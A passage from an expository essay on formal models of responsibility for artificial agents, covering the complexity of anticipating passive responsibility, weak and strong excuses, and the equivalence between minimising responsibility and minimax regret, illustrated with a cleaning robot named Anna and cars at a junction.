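To tell whether an agent anticipates passive responsibility, a program has to look for a possible starting state, a behaviour of the other agents and an alternative plan for which the agent's own plan fails and the alternative succeeds. Given all three, the program can check them quickly by simulating both plans, but finding them may take a very long search. Parker and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. Ordinary single-agent planning is also NP-complete when plans are of moderate length.

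Anticipating contributive responsibility is also NP-complete, because an agent anticipates it exactly when it anticipates passive responsibility. Contributive responsibility may be easier to anticipate than to establish afterwards, since Parker and colleagues give a higher upper bound on the complexity of establishing it.

In the toy-sharing paper, Grandi and colleagues prove that anticipating active or passive responsibility is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

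The two papers address nearly the same question about passive responsibility, but they measure the size of the problem differently. In the junction paper, the alternative plan is no longer than the plan the program is given. In the toy-sharing paper, the program receives the horizon as a binary number, so twenty digits are enough to specify a million steps. The alternative plan may then be far too long to write down or check quickly. The NP-complete result is more relevant for a robot that plans only a few dozen steps ahead.

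Lindner and colleagues find a similar contrast among ethical principles for a single agent. Checking the Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, because the program has to consider every other plan the agent could have followed. Checking a milder principle, "do no harm," requires comparing the plan only with versions of itself that leave some actions out. These versions are never longer than the original, and the problem is co-NP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for questions whose "no" answers are quick to verify. Checking a rule against intrinsically bad actions takes only one pass through the plan. Determining what an agent could have prevented therefore takes much more computation than determining whether it broke a rule.

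Constructing a strategy that avoids passive or inexcusable passive responsibility is harder still. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time needed can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem's description. When n is 10, that number has 309 digits. However, constructing a strategy that guarantees a goal falls in the same class, so requiring the strategy to avoid responsibility does not put the task in a harder complexity class.

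Checking a strategy that someone has already written is often easier. The time needed grows only moderately with the size of the strategy, though it can still grow very fast with the size of the value or of the conditions on the environment. Accounting for excuses makes the check harder. In terms of the size of the value, checking for passive responsibility is PSPACE-complete, while checking for inexcusable passive responsibility is 2EXPTIME-complete.

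All these results concern the worst case, so they do not show how a program would perform on the problems a cleaning robot meets. Parker and colleagues outline a way to find out using existing planning software. The program creates two copies of the world and requires the other agents to act identically in both. In the first copy, the agent follows its intended plan and the goal must fail, while in the second, the agent may do anything and the goal must succeed. If the software finds a solution, the agent anticipates passive responsibility. They give sample code for the two tables but leave a full implementation and tests on realistic problems to future work. De Giacomo and colleagues also describe their investigation as theoretical.

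### Adding probabilities

Anna's test treats all of Ben's possible behaviours alike, however unlikely they are. It also assumes that her actions always have the effects she expects. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* drops that assumption and replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of responsibility.

In its main example, two cars approach a snowy junction. Each can brake or not. If the first car brakes, it has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and the second has a 0.6 chance. They crash if neither stops. For any group of cars, let v be the probability of a crash when the cars in the group act as they did and the others do their best to avoid one. If neither car braked, then

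- v(both cars) = 1
- v(first car) = 0.6
- v(second car) = 0.2
- v(no cars) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

A car's degree of responsibility is the average amount by which v rises when the car joins the group, taken over every order in which the cars could join. This is the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing up a joint result. For the first car it gives

½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

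and for the second car 0.24. The two degrees add up to 0.88, which is the part of the crash probability that the cars could have removed by both braking.

The paper defines these degrees for a full set of strategies, one for each agent. But a car that does not know what the other will do can work out its degree in each case before it chooses. The same formula gives the first car these values:

| | Second car brakes | Second car does not brake |
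|---|---|---|
| First car brakes | 0 | 0 |
| First car does not brake | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Braking reduces the first car's degree of responsibility to zero whatever the second car does, even though the first car may still slide into a crash. Anna is judged the same way when she tries to water the plants and Ben blocks her.

The degrees of responsibility also depend heavily on what each car was able to do. When neither car brakes, the first has more than twice the responsibility of the second because its brakes would have been more likely to work. A manufacturer could therefore lower a car's degree of responsibility by fitting worse brakes. The formula does not penalize the car for this because choosing the brakes is not an action in the game.

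The same paper shows how to compute a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing its own strategy alone, for agents that trade responsibility against rewards such as a shorter journey. When the goals are to reach or avoid certain states, computing one takes only a moderate amount of memory (the problem is in PSPACE). But an equilibrium can guide action only if each agent can expect the others to keep to their part of it. Anna can't be sure that Ben will, and the robots in the corridor have at least two equilibria to choose from, both going left or both going right.

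## Responsibility for several values, and excuses

Anna has five tasks, and when she leaves several undone, a supervisor has to work out what she is responsible for overall. Parker and colleagues show in the Anna paper that the easiest method, testing each task for passive responsibility and combining the results, goes wrong when Anna has to choose between tasks.

### Plants or bins, but not both

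Suppose that Ben behaves the same way whatever Anna does, and consider only the plants and the bins. Anna does nothing all day. What she is responsible for depends on what else she could have done.

| | Anna's alternatives to doing nothing |
|---|---|
| Scenario A | water the plants |
| Scenario B | water the plants, or empty the bins |
| Scenario C | water the plants, or empty the bins, or do both |

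In scenario A, Anna is responsible only for the dry plants. In scenario C, she is responsible for the dry plants and the full bins together. In scenario B, she had time for only one of the two tasks. She could have prevented either the dry plants or the full bins, so she is passively responsible for each. But if the supervisor therefore holds her responsible for both together, she is as responsible in scenario B as in scenario C, even though in scenario B one task would have stayed undone whatever she did.

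Parker (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection*, gives an example in which an agent achieves a goal worth 10 points. Its other plans would have achieved a different goal worth 10, or a third goal worth 10, or the original goal plus an extra one worth 6. If we count everything that any of these plans would have changed, the agent gains 10 points for the goal it achieved and loses 10, 10 and 6 for the goals it missed, for a total of −16. But no other plan would have improved the result by more than 6 points.

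### Consistency and completeness

Parker and colleagues therefore place two requirements on responsibility for a set of outcomes. The first is consistency. An agent can be responsible for a set X only if every outcome in X actually occurred and a single alternative strategy would have prevented them all, with the other agents' strategies unchanged. In scenario B, no single strategy would have let Anna both water the plants and empty the bins, so she is not responsible for the pair of failures.

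If consistency were the only requirement, an accuser could list Anna's failures and omit what she achieved. Suppose Anna sweeps the floor on Monday and does nothing on Tuesday, and on each day she could instead have watered the plants and emptied the bins. The set "plants dry, bins full" is consistent on both days. But on Monday she also gets the floor clean, which she could not do along with the other two tasks, so she seems less responsible on Monday than on Tuesday.

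The completeness requirement deals with this by requiring any value that X does not mention to have the same status in the actual and alternative histories. Monday's set must therefore include the swept floor. However, the paper's wording requires only that some strategy of Anna's leave the unmentioned values unchanged, and the strategy she actually followed always does. So the requirement excludes nothing unless it applies to the same alternative that meets the consistency requirement.

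Parker and colleagues ensure this by defining responsibility *via* a particular alternative strategy. Let H be the actual history, and let H′ be the history that would have resulted if the agent had followed the alternative and the others had kept to their strategies. Let Ω⁺ contain every value in the value base and the negation of each. Then the agent is responsible, via that alternative, for the set

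X = Sat(Ω⁺, H) \ Sat(Ω⁺, H′)

where the backslash means "remove". X contains whatever is true of the actual history and would have been false in the other one.

For example, suppose Anna cleans the windows and sweeps the floor. The accuser's alternative is a strategy by which Anna would have watered the plants, emptied the bins and cleaned the windows.

| Task | Actual history | Alternative history | Goes into X |
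|---|---|---|---|
| Water the plants | not done | done | ¬plants |
| Empty the bins | not done | done | ¬bins |
| Clean the windows | done | done | nothing |
| Collect the litter | not done | not done | nothing |
| Sweep the floor | done | not done | floor |

Anna is responsible for {¬plants, ¬bins, floor}. To rank such sets, Parker and colleagues subtract the number of violated values from the number of satisfied ones at each level of priority. Anna's set scores 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the score of 0 for being responsible for nothing (∅).

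They prove that this score equals the number of values satisfied in the actual history minus the number satisfied in the alternative, here 2 − 3 = −1. Values satisfied in both histories or in neither don't affect the score, and each of the others adds or subtracts one. So a responsibility set is worse than ∅ exactly when the alternative would have produced a better history.

In this extended sense, an agent is passively responsible for X if it is responsible for X via at least one alternative. It can therefore be responsible for each of several sets without being responsible for their union. In scenario B, Anna is responsible for {¬plants} via watering and for {¬bins} via emptying the bins, but not for {¬plants, ¬bins}.

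Responsibility for a set also does not always carry over to its subsets. If Anna's only alternative had been to water the plants and empty the bins, she would be responsible for {¬plants, ¬bins} but not for {¬plants}, because the smaller set leaves out the bins she would also have emptied. A supervisor who cares only about the plants can still use the single-value definition. Anna can also be responsible for a set that is to her credit, such as {plants} if she waters the plants when she could have done nothing.

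### The accuser and the excuse

Parker and colleagues compare holding an agent responsible to putting it on trial. An accuser names an alternative strategy and points out that the agent would have prevented the violation by following it. An agent is passively responsible for a violation exactly when an accuser can make such an accusation.

For accusers who have seen only the history, De Giacomo and colleagues propose a low standard of proof. The agent is responsible if at least one behaviour of its environment fits the history and would have let the agent succeed by acting differently. If Ben sat on a bench all day and Anna never went near the plants, Anna is responsible for the plants being dry, because Ben might have stayed on the bench if she had tried to water them.

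Anna may have a good answer even to an accuser who knows everything. Suppose she can work in the east wing or the west wing, and Ben will spend the day in one of them and get in her way if she works there.

| Tasks done | Ben is in the west wing | Ben is in the east wing |
|---|---|---|
| Anna works in the east wing | 2 | 0 |
| Anna works in the west wing | 0 | 2 |

If Anna chooses the east wing and Ben is there, she completes no tasks, whereas she would have completed two in the west wing. She is passively responsible for both failures. But she could not have known where Ben would be, and she would have run the same risk in the west wing. Parker and colleagues think it "somewhat unfair" to hold this against her.

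They therefore allow her an excuse. A weak excuse is a possible behaviour of the other agents under which the agent's strategy would have produced a strictly better history than the accuser's alternative. Anna can reply that if Ben had been in the west wing, she would have done better in the east. It doesn't matter how likely this was. Parker and colleagues define excuses only for responsibility sets that are no better than ∅, because it is unclear what it would mean to excuse a good outcome.

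An excuse applies to one accusation at a time. Suppose Anna stays on her charger all day while Ben is in the west wing, and the accuser says she should have worked in the east wing. She has no weak excuse, because wherever Ben is, staying on the charger never gets more done than working in the east wing.

An agent bears inexcusable passive responsibility for X if it is responsible for X via some alternative against which it has no weak excuse. This means the alternative would have done at least as well as the agent's own strategy, whatever the other agents did. As in the single-value case, an agent can always avoid inexcusable passive responsibility for sets worse than ∅ by choosing a strategy that no other strategy dominates.

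Parker and colleagues also define a version for a single value, which they call liability. An agent is liable for a violation if some alternative would have prevented it and, whatever the other agents did, would have done at least as well by the whole value base. In the charger example, Anna is liable for both undone tasks. They state that an agent is liable for a violation exactly when the violation belongs to some set for which the agent is inexcusably responsible.

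This equivalence holds only if we ignore sets that are better than ∅. Suppose Anna swept the floor and cleaned the windows on a day when she could have watered the plants instead. She is responsible for {¬plants, floor, windows}, which is a good set, so the paper defines no excuse for it. Taken literally, the paper's definitions would make her inexcusably responsible for the dry plants, even though she got more done than she would have by watering them.

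### Why not ask for a stronger excuse?

Even if Anna's choice lost her three tasks, she has a weak excuse if she can name a case in which it would have gained her just one. Parker and colleagues consider requiring a strong excuse. This is a behaviour of the others under which the agent's strategy would have beaten the accuser's alternative by at least as much as the alternative in fact beat it. Every strong excuse is also a weak one. In the two wings, Anna has a strong excuse, because she lost two tasks and might have gained two.

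They reject the requirement because of an example in which each agent has three strategies. Here Anna's are three routes through the shopping centre, and the numbers are how many tasks she completes.

| | Ben is in the lobby | Ben is in the café | Ben is in the garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red route | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Green route | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Blue route | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Suppose Anna takes the green route and Ben is in the lobby. She completes no tasks, but would have completed three on the red route. She has a strong excuse only if there is a case in which green beats red by at least three tasks. Green beats red by only one task when Ben is in the café and by two when he is in the garden, so she has no strong excuse. This implies that she should have preferred red to green.

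If she takes the blue route and Ben is in the café, green would have been three tasks better, and blue never beats green by more than two, so she should have preferred green. If she takes the red route and Ben is in the garden, blue would have been three tasks better, and red never beats blue by more than two, so she should have preferred blue. Red is better than green, green is better than blue, and blue is better than red. An agent cannot use this ranking to choose a route, because every route has another ranked above it.

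Weak excuses cannot produce such a cycle. If Anna has no weak excuse for choosing green over red, then red does at least as well as green wherever Ben is. If green also does at least as well as blue wherever Ben is, then so does red. In the table, each route beats each of the others for at least one of Ben's locations, so Anna has a weak excuse for choosing any route over any other, and the method does not rank them.

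The cycle is a serious objection to using strong excuses to choose a strategy, which is the main purpose of the Anna paper. It matters less to a supervisor assessing a day that is already over. If Anna took the green route and Ben was in the lobby, the supervisor can reasonably say that her choice lost three tasks and could have gained at most two, without ranking the routes in general.

### The reckless driver

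A one-step example, which uses Parker and colleagues' definitions but is not theirs, shows how much weak excuses can excuse. Two cars arrive at a junction at the same moment, and each can move or wait. The first car has two values, "no collision ever occurs" at the top level and "the first car gets across" below it.

| | Second car waits | Second car moves |
|---|---|---|
| First car moves | no collision, gets across | collision, does not get across |
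| First car waits | no collision, does not get across | no collision, does not get across |

Both cars move and collide. The accuser says the first car should have waited. Waiting would have prevented the collision but would not have got the car across, so via this alternative the car is responsible only for the collision, {¬no-collision}.

But the first car has a weak excuse. If the second car had waited, the first would have crossed safely, so moving would have been better than waiting. The first car is therefore neither inexcusably responsible nor liable for the crash. A human driver who offered this defence would be saying that they would have saved some time if the other car had stopped.

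The first car has no strong excuse. It could at best have gained a crossing by moving, whereas it would have avoided a collision by waiting. The value base ranks any difference in collisions above any difference in crossings.

Suppose both cars wait. The accuser says the first car should have moved, since the way was clear. The car's excuse is that the second car might have moved too, in which case waiting would have prevented a collision. This excuse is strong because preventing a collision ranks above what was actually lost by waiting. Accepting only strong excuses therefore clears the cautious car but not the reckless one, whereas accepting weak excuses as well clears both.

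Allowing more steps would not remove the reckless car's excuse. Any strategy that begins by waiting will do worse against some behaviour of the second car, such as waiting at the first step and then moving exactly when the first car does.

The excuse comes from the car's goal of getting across. If avoiding collisions were its only value, waiting would do at least as well as moving in every case, and moving would be inexcusable. More generally, adding a value at the bottom of the value base can give an agent new weak excuses for preferring one strategy to another, but it can never remove an old one. The new value matters only in cases where the existing values tie, and it may break such a tie in the agent's favour. Designers could therefore make a car's collisions easier to excuse by giving it trivial extra goals.

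De Giacomo and colleagues also use the term "inexcusable passive responsibility", but they would reach the opposite verdict on the reckless car. They compare strategies only by whether each strategy avoids the outcome. Waiting avoids a collision whatever the second car does, so the first car has no excuse for moving. They say such an agent cannot use ignorance of what its environment would do as an excuse.

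However, judging one value at a time creates a different problem. For getting across the junction, moving is never worse than waiting and is sometimes better. So a car that waits at a clear junction is inexcusably responsible for not crossing, even if it waited only to avoid a crash. Whether it moves or waits, the car risks inexcusable responsibility for violating one of its values, and the definition doesn't account for one value mattering far more than the other.

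In *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025) renamed their single-value notion "strong passive responsibility". The new name avoids the clash with the Anna paper, but it is easy to confuse with strong excuses.

Parker and colleagues have a partial defence. They say that an excuse reduces an agent's responsibility but may not remove it entirely, and they recommend that agents minimise ordinary passive responsibility as well as the inexcusable kind. The reckless car is still passively responsible for the crash. But the cautious car also has an excuse, so having one does little to distinguish conduct that deserves criticism from conduct that does not.

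### How this compares with ordinary excuses

Philosophers usually distinguish excuses from justifications. Austin (1956) explained that someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that what they did was bad, whereas someone who offers an excuse admits that it was bad but does not accept full responsibility. For example, someone who dropped a tea-tray could justify it by saying that an emotional storm was about to break out, or excuse it by saying that there was a wasp.

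In the formal model, an agent needs no excuse if she has the most familiar kind of justification, which is that she violated one value to satisfy a more important one. Suppose that Anna leaves the plants dry because she is mopping up a spill, and that her value base ranks preventing falls above watering plants. If someone would otherwise have slipped, she is responsible for {nobody falls, ¬plants}. This set is better than ∅, so she has nothing to excuse. The result depends on completeness, which requires the set to include what she gained as well as what she gave up.

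A weak excuse is harder to classify. Parker and colleagues describe it as a "rational justification" for choosing one strategy over another. When Anna picks the wrong wing, she can admit that the outcome was bad and still deny that her choice was wrong. *Justifications and Excuses* (2004) examines a similar dispute over whether someone who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief has a justification or only an excuse. It finds that the disagreement is partly about how far justification concerns agents rather than actions. Anna's case differs slightly because she had no belief about where Ben was. The reckless car's weak excuse, however, would not ordinarily count as either a justification or an excuse.

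The formal excuse most resembles a plea of ignorance, but it covers only ignorance of what other agents will do. It would not excuse the doctor who did not know that his drug was dangerous.

We would also normally ask whether the agent could easily have found out. Suppose Anna could have checked a camera to see which wing Ben was in, but went straight to the east wing and found him there. We would hardly excuse a human cleaner who hadn't bothered to look. Anna still has a weak excuse, because one of Ben's possible strategies is to leave her alone if she goes straight to the east wing, but follow and block her if she checks the camera first. Against that strategy, not looking would have been better. Nobody expects Ben to behave like this, but the excuse stands unless the designers rule such behaviour out.

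Compulsion in the model is either physical or by threat. If Ben physically prevents Anna from watering the plants, she has no accusation to answer. A threat leaves the agent with a choice. The driver who gave his car to an armed man could have refused, which might have prevented the injuries at the bank. He has a weak excuse if the man might have shot him for refusing and his own survival is one of his values. The excuse is strong if his survival ranks at least as high as the safety of the people at the bank. A threat to smash Anna would give her an excuse only if being smashed would violate one of her values, for instance by leaving her tasks undone.

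Another difference is that the formal excuse depends only on what would have happened if the others had behaved differently, not on the agent's reasons. If the reckless car had picked its action at random, without considering whether the second car might wait, it would have the same excuse as a car that had considered this carefully. *The Defence-First Approach to Responsibility* (Chevarie Cossette, 2024), by contrast, roughly defines an excused person as one who did wrong but had no ill intent.

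The lack of a formal excuse also does not by itself establish that the agent is to blame, although the word "inexcusable" suggests it. Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, distinguishes judging that an act is wrong from judging that the agent is to blame for it. Inexcusable passive responsibility is closer to the judgment about the act, since it means the agent could have chosen a strategy that was never worse and would in fact have turned out better.

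## Why minimising responsibility is minimising regret

An excuse answers an accusation about one alternative, and Anna may have several strategies for which she can answer every accusation. To choose among them in the morning, she needs a way to compare all her strategies at once without knowing what Ben will do. Minimax regret is one rule that decision theorists had already developed for this kind of problem.

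### Savage's ladder

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage (1972) imagines a person who is about to use a ladder when he realises it may be defective. If he throws it away and buys another, he loses 1 unit. If he uses it, he gains 1 unit if it is sound, but loses 10 if it is defective and he gets hurt.

The regret of a choice s in circumstances b is the gap between what s achieves and the best that any choice would have achieved in the same circumstances:

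R(s, b) = max u(s′, b) − u(s, b)

where u is the payoff and the maximum is over all the available choices s′. Minimax regret tells the person to find the largest regret that each choice could lead to, and to pick the choice for which this is smallest. The last row of the table is not in the book. It supposes that the person can test the ladder for free and that the test is right 95% of the time, and it gives average payoffs.

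| | Payoff if defective | Payoff if sound | Regret if defective | Regret if sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw it away | −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Use it | −10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Do as the test suggests | −1.45 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

A pessimist, who looks only at the worst payoff, throws the ladder away even if the test finds it sound, because no other choice guarantees that he will lose no more than 1. Savage thought this absurd and concluded that the pessimistic rule was useless for statistics. Under minimax regret, the best choice is to follow the test, because the largest regret is then 0.45 instead of 2 or 9.

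Parker and colleagues credit the idea to Savage, who published it in 1951, and to Jürg Niehans, who arrived at it independently in 1948. Savage called the gap "loss". He thought the word "regret" was "charged with emotion" and might suggest that the person always finds out what he missed. Someone who throws away a sound ladder has a formal regret of 2 even if he never learns that it was sound.

Savage also let people choose by tossing a coin, which can reduce the largest average regret. Anna's strategies do not include random choices.

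### Regret as a set of values

Anna has no payoffs to subtract, because her value base only sorts values into levels. Parker and colleagues therefore subtract sets, as they do for responsibility. If H is the actual history and H′ is the one that an alternative strategy would have produced against the same behaviour of the others, the regret from H to H′ is

Sat(Ω⁺, H) \ Sat(Ω⁺, H′)

Suppose Anna empties the bins but doesn't water the plants. If she could have watered the plants only by leaving the bins full, her regret is {¬plants, bins}, which contains the value she avoidably violated and the value she satisfied in exchange. If she could have done both, her regret is {¬plants}, which is worse because emptying the bins no longer counts as compensation.

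A strategy can lead to many such sets, depending on what the others do and which alternative we compare it with. Its anticipated regret is the worst of these sets. For any given behaviour of the others, the worst set comes from comparing the strategy with the best history the agent could have achieved.

Parker and colleagues think sets are easier than numbers to explain to people without technical training. If a program reports a regret of 0.8 for one strategy and 0.4 for another, the user can't tell what is at stake. With sets, it can report that both strategies might leave the plants dry when this was avoidable, but that one would at least get the bins emptied. They did not test this on users.

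An agent's anticipated responsibility for several values is defined in the same way, as the worst set of values it could turn out to be responsible for violating. One alternative, using the best set, doesn't work because if Ben might block every task, every strategy has a possible result in which Anna is responsible for nothing.

The other possibility is to pool everything the agent might be responsible for across all the ways the other agents could act. Suppose one strategy always completes four tasks out of five, but Ben's actions determine which of three tasks it misses. A second strategy always completes the same three tasks. If Anna could always have done a missed task by giving up the others, she might be responsible for missing any of three tasks under the first strategy, but only either of two under the second. Pooling therefore favours the second strategy, even though it always completes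 fewer tasks. To avoid this, Parker and colleagues take each responsibility set from a single history.

### Three results and their proofs

Suppose Anna has three possible rounds of the shopping centre. The numbers of tasks she completes again depend on where Ben is.

| | Ben is in the café | Ben is in the lobby | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long round | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Short round | 2 | 1 | 2 |
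| Garden round | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In each column, the best possible result is three tasks. The long round falls short by two tasks if Ben is in the lobby, the short round by one or two, and the garden round by three if Ben is in the café. All five tasks are on the same level, so regret here is the number of tasks by which Anna falls short.

Parker and colleagues first prove that a strategy minimises anticipated passive responsibility if and only if it minimises anticipated regret:

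1. The set for which an agent is responsible via some alternative is also its regret about that alternative, since both are the actual history's set minus the alternative's.
2. So for each strategy, the sets for which the agent might be responsible are exactly the regrets it might have, and the worst of them is the same.
3. Strategies that minimise one therefore minimise the other.

In the example, these are the long and short rounds. The proof is short because the two definitions describe the same sets, so the theorem is not independent evidence that either is a good guide to action. But it means that anything decision theorists have learned about minimax regret, including the objections to it, also applies to minimising passive responsibility.

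Second, Parker and colleagues prove that a strategy minimises anticipated inexcusable passive responsibility if and only if no other strategy dominates it. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do and better in at least one case. The long round dominates the short round.

1. No strategy can have an anticipated responsibility better than ∅, because comparing a strategy with itself always gives ∅.
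2. Take an undominated strategy, and suppose an accuser names an alternative that would have produced a better history. Because the alternative does not dominate the agent's strategy, there is some other case in which the agent's strategy does better. That case is a weak excuse.
3. So an agent with an undominated strategy has an excuse whenever it is responsible for a set worse than ∅. Its anticipated inexcusable responsibility is no worse than ∅, which is the minimum.
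4. Now take a dominated strategy. In some case the strategy that dominates it does better, and in no case does it do worse. In the first case the agent is responsible for a set worse than ∅ and has no excuse.
5. At least one undominated strategy always exists, since a fixed horizon allows only finitely many different strategies. By step 3 it does better, so the dominated strategy does not minimise inexcusable responsibility.

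De Giacomo and colleagues found a link between inexcusable responsibility and best-effort strategies, and this result extends it to several values. In the example, the long and garden rounds are undominated.

Neither requirement implies the other. The short round minimises regret but is dominated, while the garden round is undominated but doesn't minimise regret. However, Parker and colleagues' third result is that there is always a strategy that meets both, as the long round does here.

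1. Since there are finitely many strategies, at least one minimises regret.
2. If another strategy dominates it, that strategy does at least as well whatever the others do. In each case it therefore falls short of the best possible history by no more, and its largest regret is no greater.
3. The dominating strategy therefore minimises regret too. If it is itself dominated, we repeat the argument.
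4. This cannot go on forever, because dominance never runs in a circle. The last strategy we reach minimises regret and is undominated.

Parker and colleagues recommend that agents minimise their largest regret and also avoid dominated choices. Savage had combined the same two requirements in his own rule. He noted that several choices may minimise the largest regret, that at least one of them is always undominated, and that the person should rule out the dominated ones.

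### When regret favours a dominated plan

Step 2 of the last proof assumes that a better history always means a smaller regret. This assumption can fail in an earlier version of the theory, where Parker allowed designers to rank sets of values in any consistent order.

Suppose emptying the bins normally matters more than sweeping the floor, because sweeping around litter achieves little. But sweeping matters more once the litter is gone. Anna has two plans, and Ben can behave in only one way.

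| | Litter | Bins | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | collected | emptied | not swept |
| Second plan | collected | not emptied | swept |

The second plan produces the better history, since the litter is collected under both plans. But subtracting one set from the other removes what they share, including the litter. The regret for the first plan is {bins, ¬floor}, and for the second {¬bins, floor}. Without the litter, the ranking puts the bins above the floor, so the first plan has the smaller regret. Anna would therefore choose the first plan, although it produces the worse history in the only possible case.

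The ranking in the Anna paper rules this out because each value counts the same whatever other values the history satisfies. At each level, we score a regret set as we score a responsibility set, by taking the number of values satisfied in the actual history and subtracting the number satisfied in the alternative. For regret, the alternative is the best possible history. When we compare two strategies against the same behaviour of the others, we subtract the same number for both. This doesn't change which strategy scores higher at any level, so the strategy with the better history has the smaller regret.

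This means designers can't directly specify that sweeping becomes more important once Anna has collected the litter, but they can do so indirectly by adding the value "the litter is collected and the floor is swept" at a level above the bins. The combination then counts as a separate value in the ranking, and dominance still holds.

### Parker's experiment

Parker ran a simple simulation to test how well a regret-minimising agent does in practice, which none of these results shows. Two agents each chose one of four actions. For each of the sixteen pairs of actions, the program randomly set which of four values the outcome satisfied. It ran 100,000 rounds for every pairing of agent types, with new random outcomes each time.

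Parker tested five kinds of agent. Optimistic agents chose by the best case, pessimistic agents chose by the worst case, and a third kind chose at random. The other two kinds minimised regret. One counted only what a single alternative would have changed, which is close to the definition in the Anna paper. The other combined everything that any alternative would have changed.

The values had numerical weights instead of levels. In the first version, both agents gave them weights of 40, 10, 0 and −50, the last for an outcome that both wanted to avoid. The second version swapped one agent's 10 and 0. In the third, each agent gave a weight of 40 to a value that was worth nothing to the other, and the one positive value they shared was worth only 10. In all three versions, the best possible result for an agent was worth 50.

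The table gives average scores. The scores with a random partner were nearly the same in all three versions, so the last column gives their range.

| Agent | Optimistic partner, same weights | Optimistic partner, some disagreement | Optimistic partner, strong disagreement | Random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 33.2 | 24.0 | 19.0 | 8.9 to 9.1 |
| Pessimistic | 21.4 | 20.5 | 16.4 | 12.3 to 12.4 |
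| Regret, single alternative | 29.4 | 26.4 | 20.1 | 13.6 to 13.7 |
| Regret, pooled | 24.2 | 23.2 | 18.2 | 13.1 to 13.3 |
| Random | 9.2 | 8.3 | 5.5 | −0.1 to 0 |

Optimism works well between two agents with the same weights because both aim for the same set of results. But on average about two of the sixteen results are worth the full 50, so each agent may aim for a different one. A joint planner that chose both actions to do as well as possible for the worse-off agent averaged 48.5 with the first weights, 47.3 with the second and 44.4 with the third. Even the best pair of separate agents fell far short of these averages.

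Parker concludes that optimism is effective when the agents' values are closely aligned and the partner behaves somewhat rationally, and that minimising regret against a single alternative is effective when values differ significantly or the partner is irrational. He writes that the optimist did best with every non-random partner in the first two versions, but in his figures for the second, the regret-minimising agent scored 26.4 with an optimistic partner and the optimist scored 24.

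The result with random partners is the most relevant to Anna, who has no reason to expect Ben to share her aims. Regret minimisation beat both optimism and pessimism with these partners. However, Parker did not test an agent that chose the action with the highest average score across the partner's four actions. No method can do better on average against a partner who picks each action equally often. A rough calculation suggests that the untested agent would have scored about 17, so minimising regret achieved most, but not all, of the possible score.

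Parker calls the experiment "quite preliminary", because each plan was only one action long and the results of actions were completely random. He wanted to try longer plans, more realistic settings and more than two agents. The experiment also used weights that let gains on the two lesser values (40 and 10) fully offset a loss on the greatest one (50), which the level-by-level ranking forbids. It therefore supports the general idea of minimising regret more than it supports the particular version in the Anna paper.

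### An option that nobody takes

Minimax regret has a well-known peculiarity, and the equivalence theorem implies that minimising responsibility has it too. This example uses Parker and colleagues' definitions but is not from their paper. Anna can always choose strategy a or b, but she can choose c only when a service corridor is unlocked. The five tasks are again equally important, and Ben spends the day either upstairs or downstairs.

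| | Ben is upstairs | Ben is downstairs | Largest regret, corridor locked | Largest regret, corridor unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy a | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Strategy b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Strategy c | 0 | 5 | not available | 4 |

When the corridor is locked, Anna can complete at most four tasks if Ben is upstairs and two if he is downstairs. Strategy a could fall short of that maximum by up to two tasks and b by up to three, so she chooses a. When the corridor is unlocked, she could complete five tasks if Ben is downstairs. Strategy a could now fall short by up to five, b still by three and c by four, so she chooses b. Unlocking a corridor that she does not use has made her switch from a to b, although both strategies achieve the same as before. No strategy dominates another in either situation, so requiring her to choose an undominated strategy does not prevent the switch.

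This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding or removing an option should not change the choice between the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) concludes that no single preference order can describe a regret minimiser. Whether Anna prefers a to b depends on what else she could do.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable option. Anna has only five tasks, which limits how good an added strategy can be. But giving her a new ability could still change how she behaves on days when she doesn't use it, so designers would have to recheck her choices each time they added one.

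Savage discussed an objection of this kind by the statistician Herman Chernoff. It would be absurd for a customer who was going to buy chicken to switch to duck on hearing that the butcher also has goose. Savage agreed that a rule that allows such switches could not be identifying the best option. He defended minimax regret only as a rule of thumb for when people cannot say which option is best.

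He also thought the same behaviour might be reasonable for a group. A committee planning a banquet might be about to agree on chicken, hear that goose is available, and compromise on duck. We can treat Ben's two possible locations as a committee of two, with each member certain that he will be in a different one. The member who expects Ben downstairs thinks strategy a wastes two tasks when the corridor is locked and five when it is unlocked. Strategy b is then the compromise, because neither member thinks it wastes more than three.

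Responsibility should depend to some extent on the options an agent did not choose, because otherwise we could not distinguish someone who failed to help from someone who was unable to. Suppose Anna follows strategy a and Ben is downstairs, so she completes no tasks. She could have completed two if the corridor was locked and five if it was unlocked. She is responsible for more in the second case because she could have prevented more.

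Strategy c also differs from an irrelevant option, such as driving into a wall. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states a weaker condition, that an added option should make no difference if, in every case, one of the original options is still among the best. Minimax regret meets this condition because such an addition leaves the best possible result in every case unchanged, so the regrets of the original options stay the same. The service corridor matters only because it makes three more tasks achievable when Ben is downstairs.

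The switch from a to b is harder to justify. If Ben is downstairs, unlocking the corridor adds three tasks to the regret of each strategy. This raises a's largest regret from two to five. It raises b's regret from zero to three, but b's largest regret stays the same because its regret if Ben is upstairs was already at least three. The same increase therefore counts only against a.

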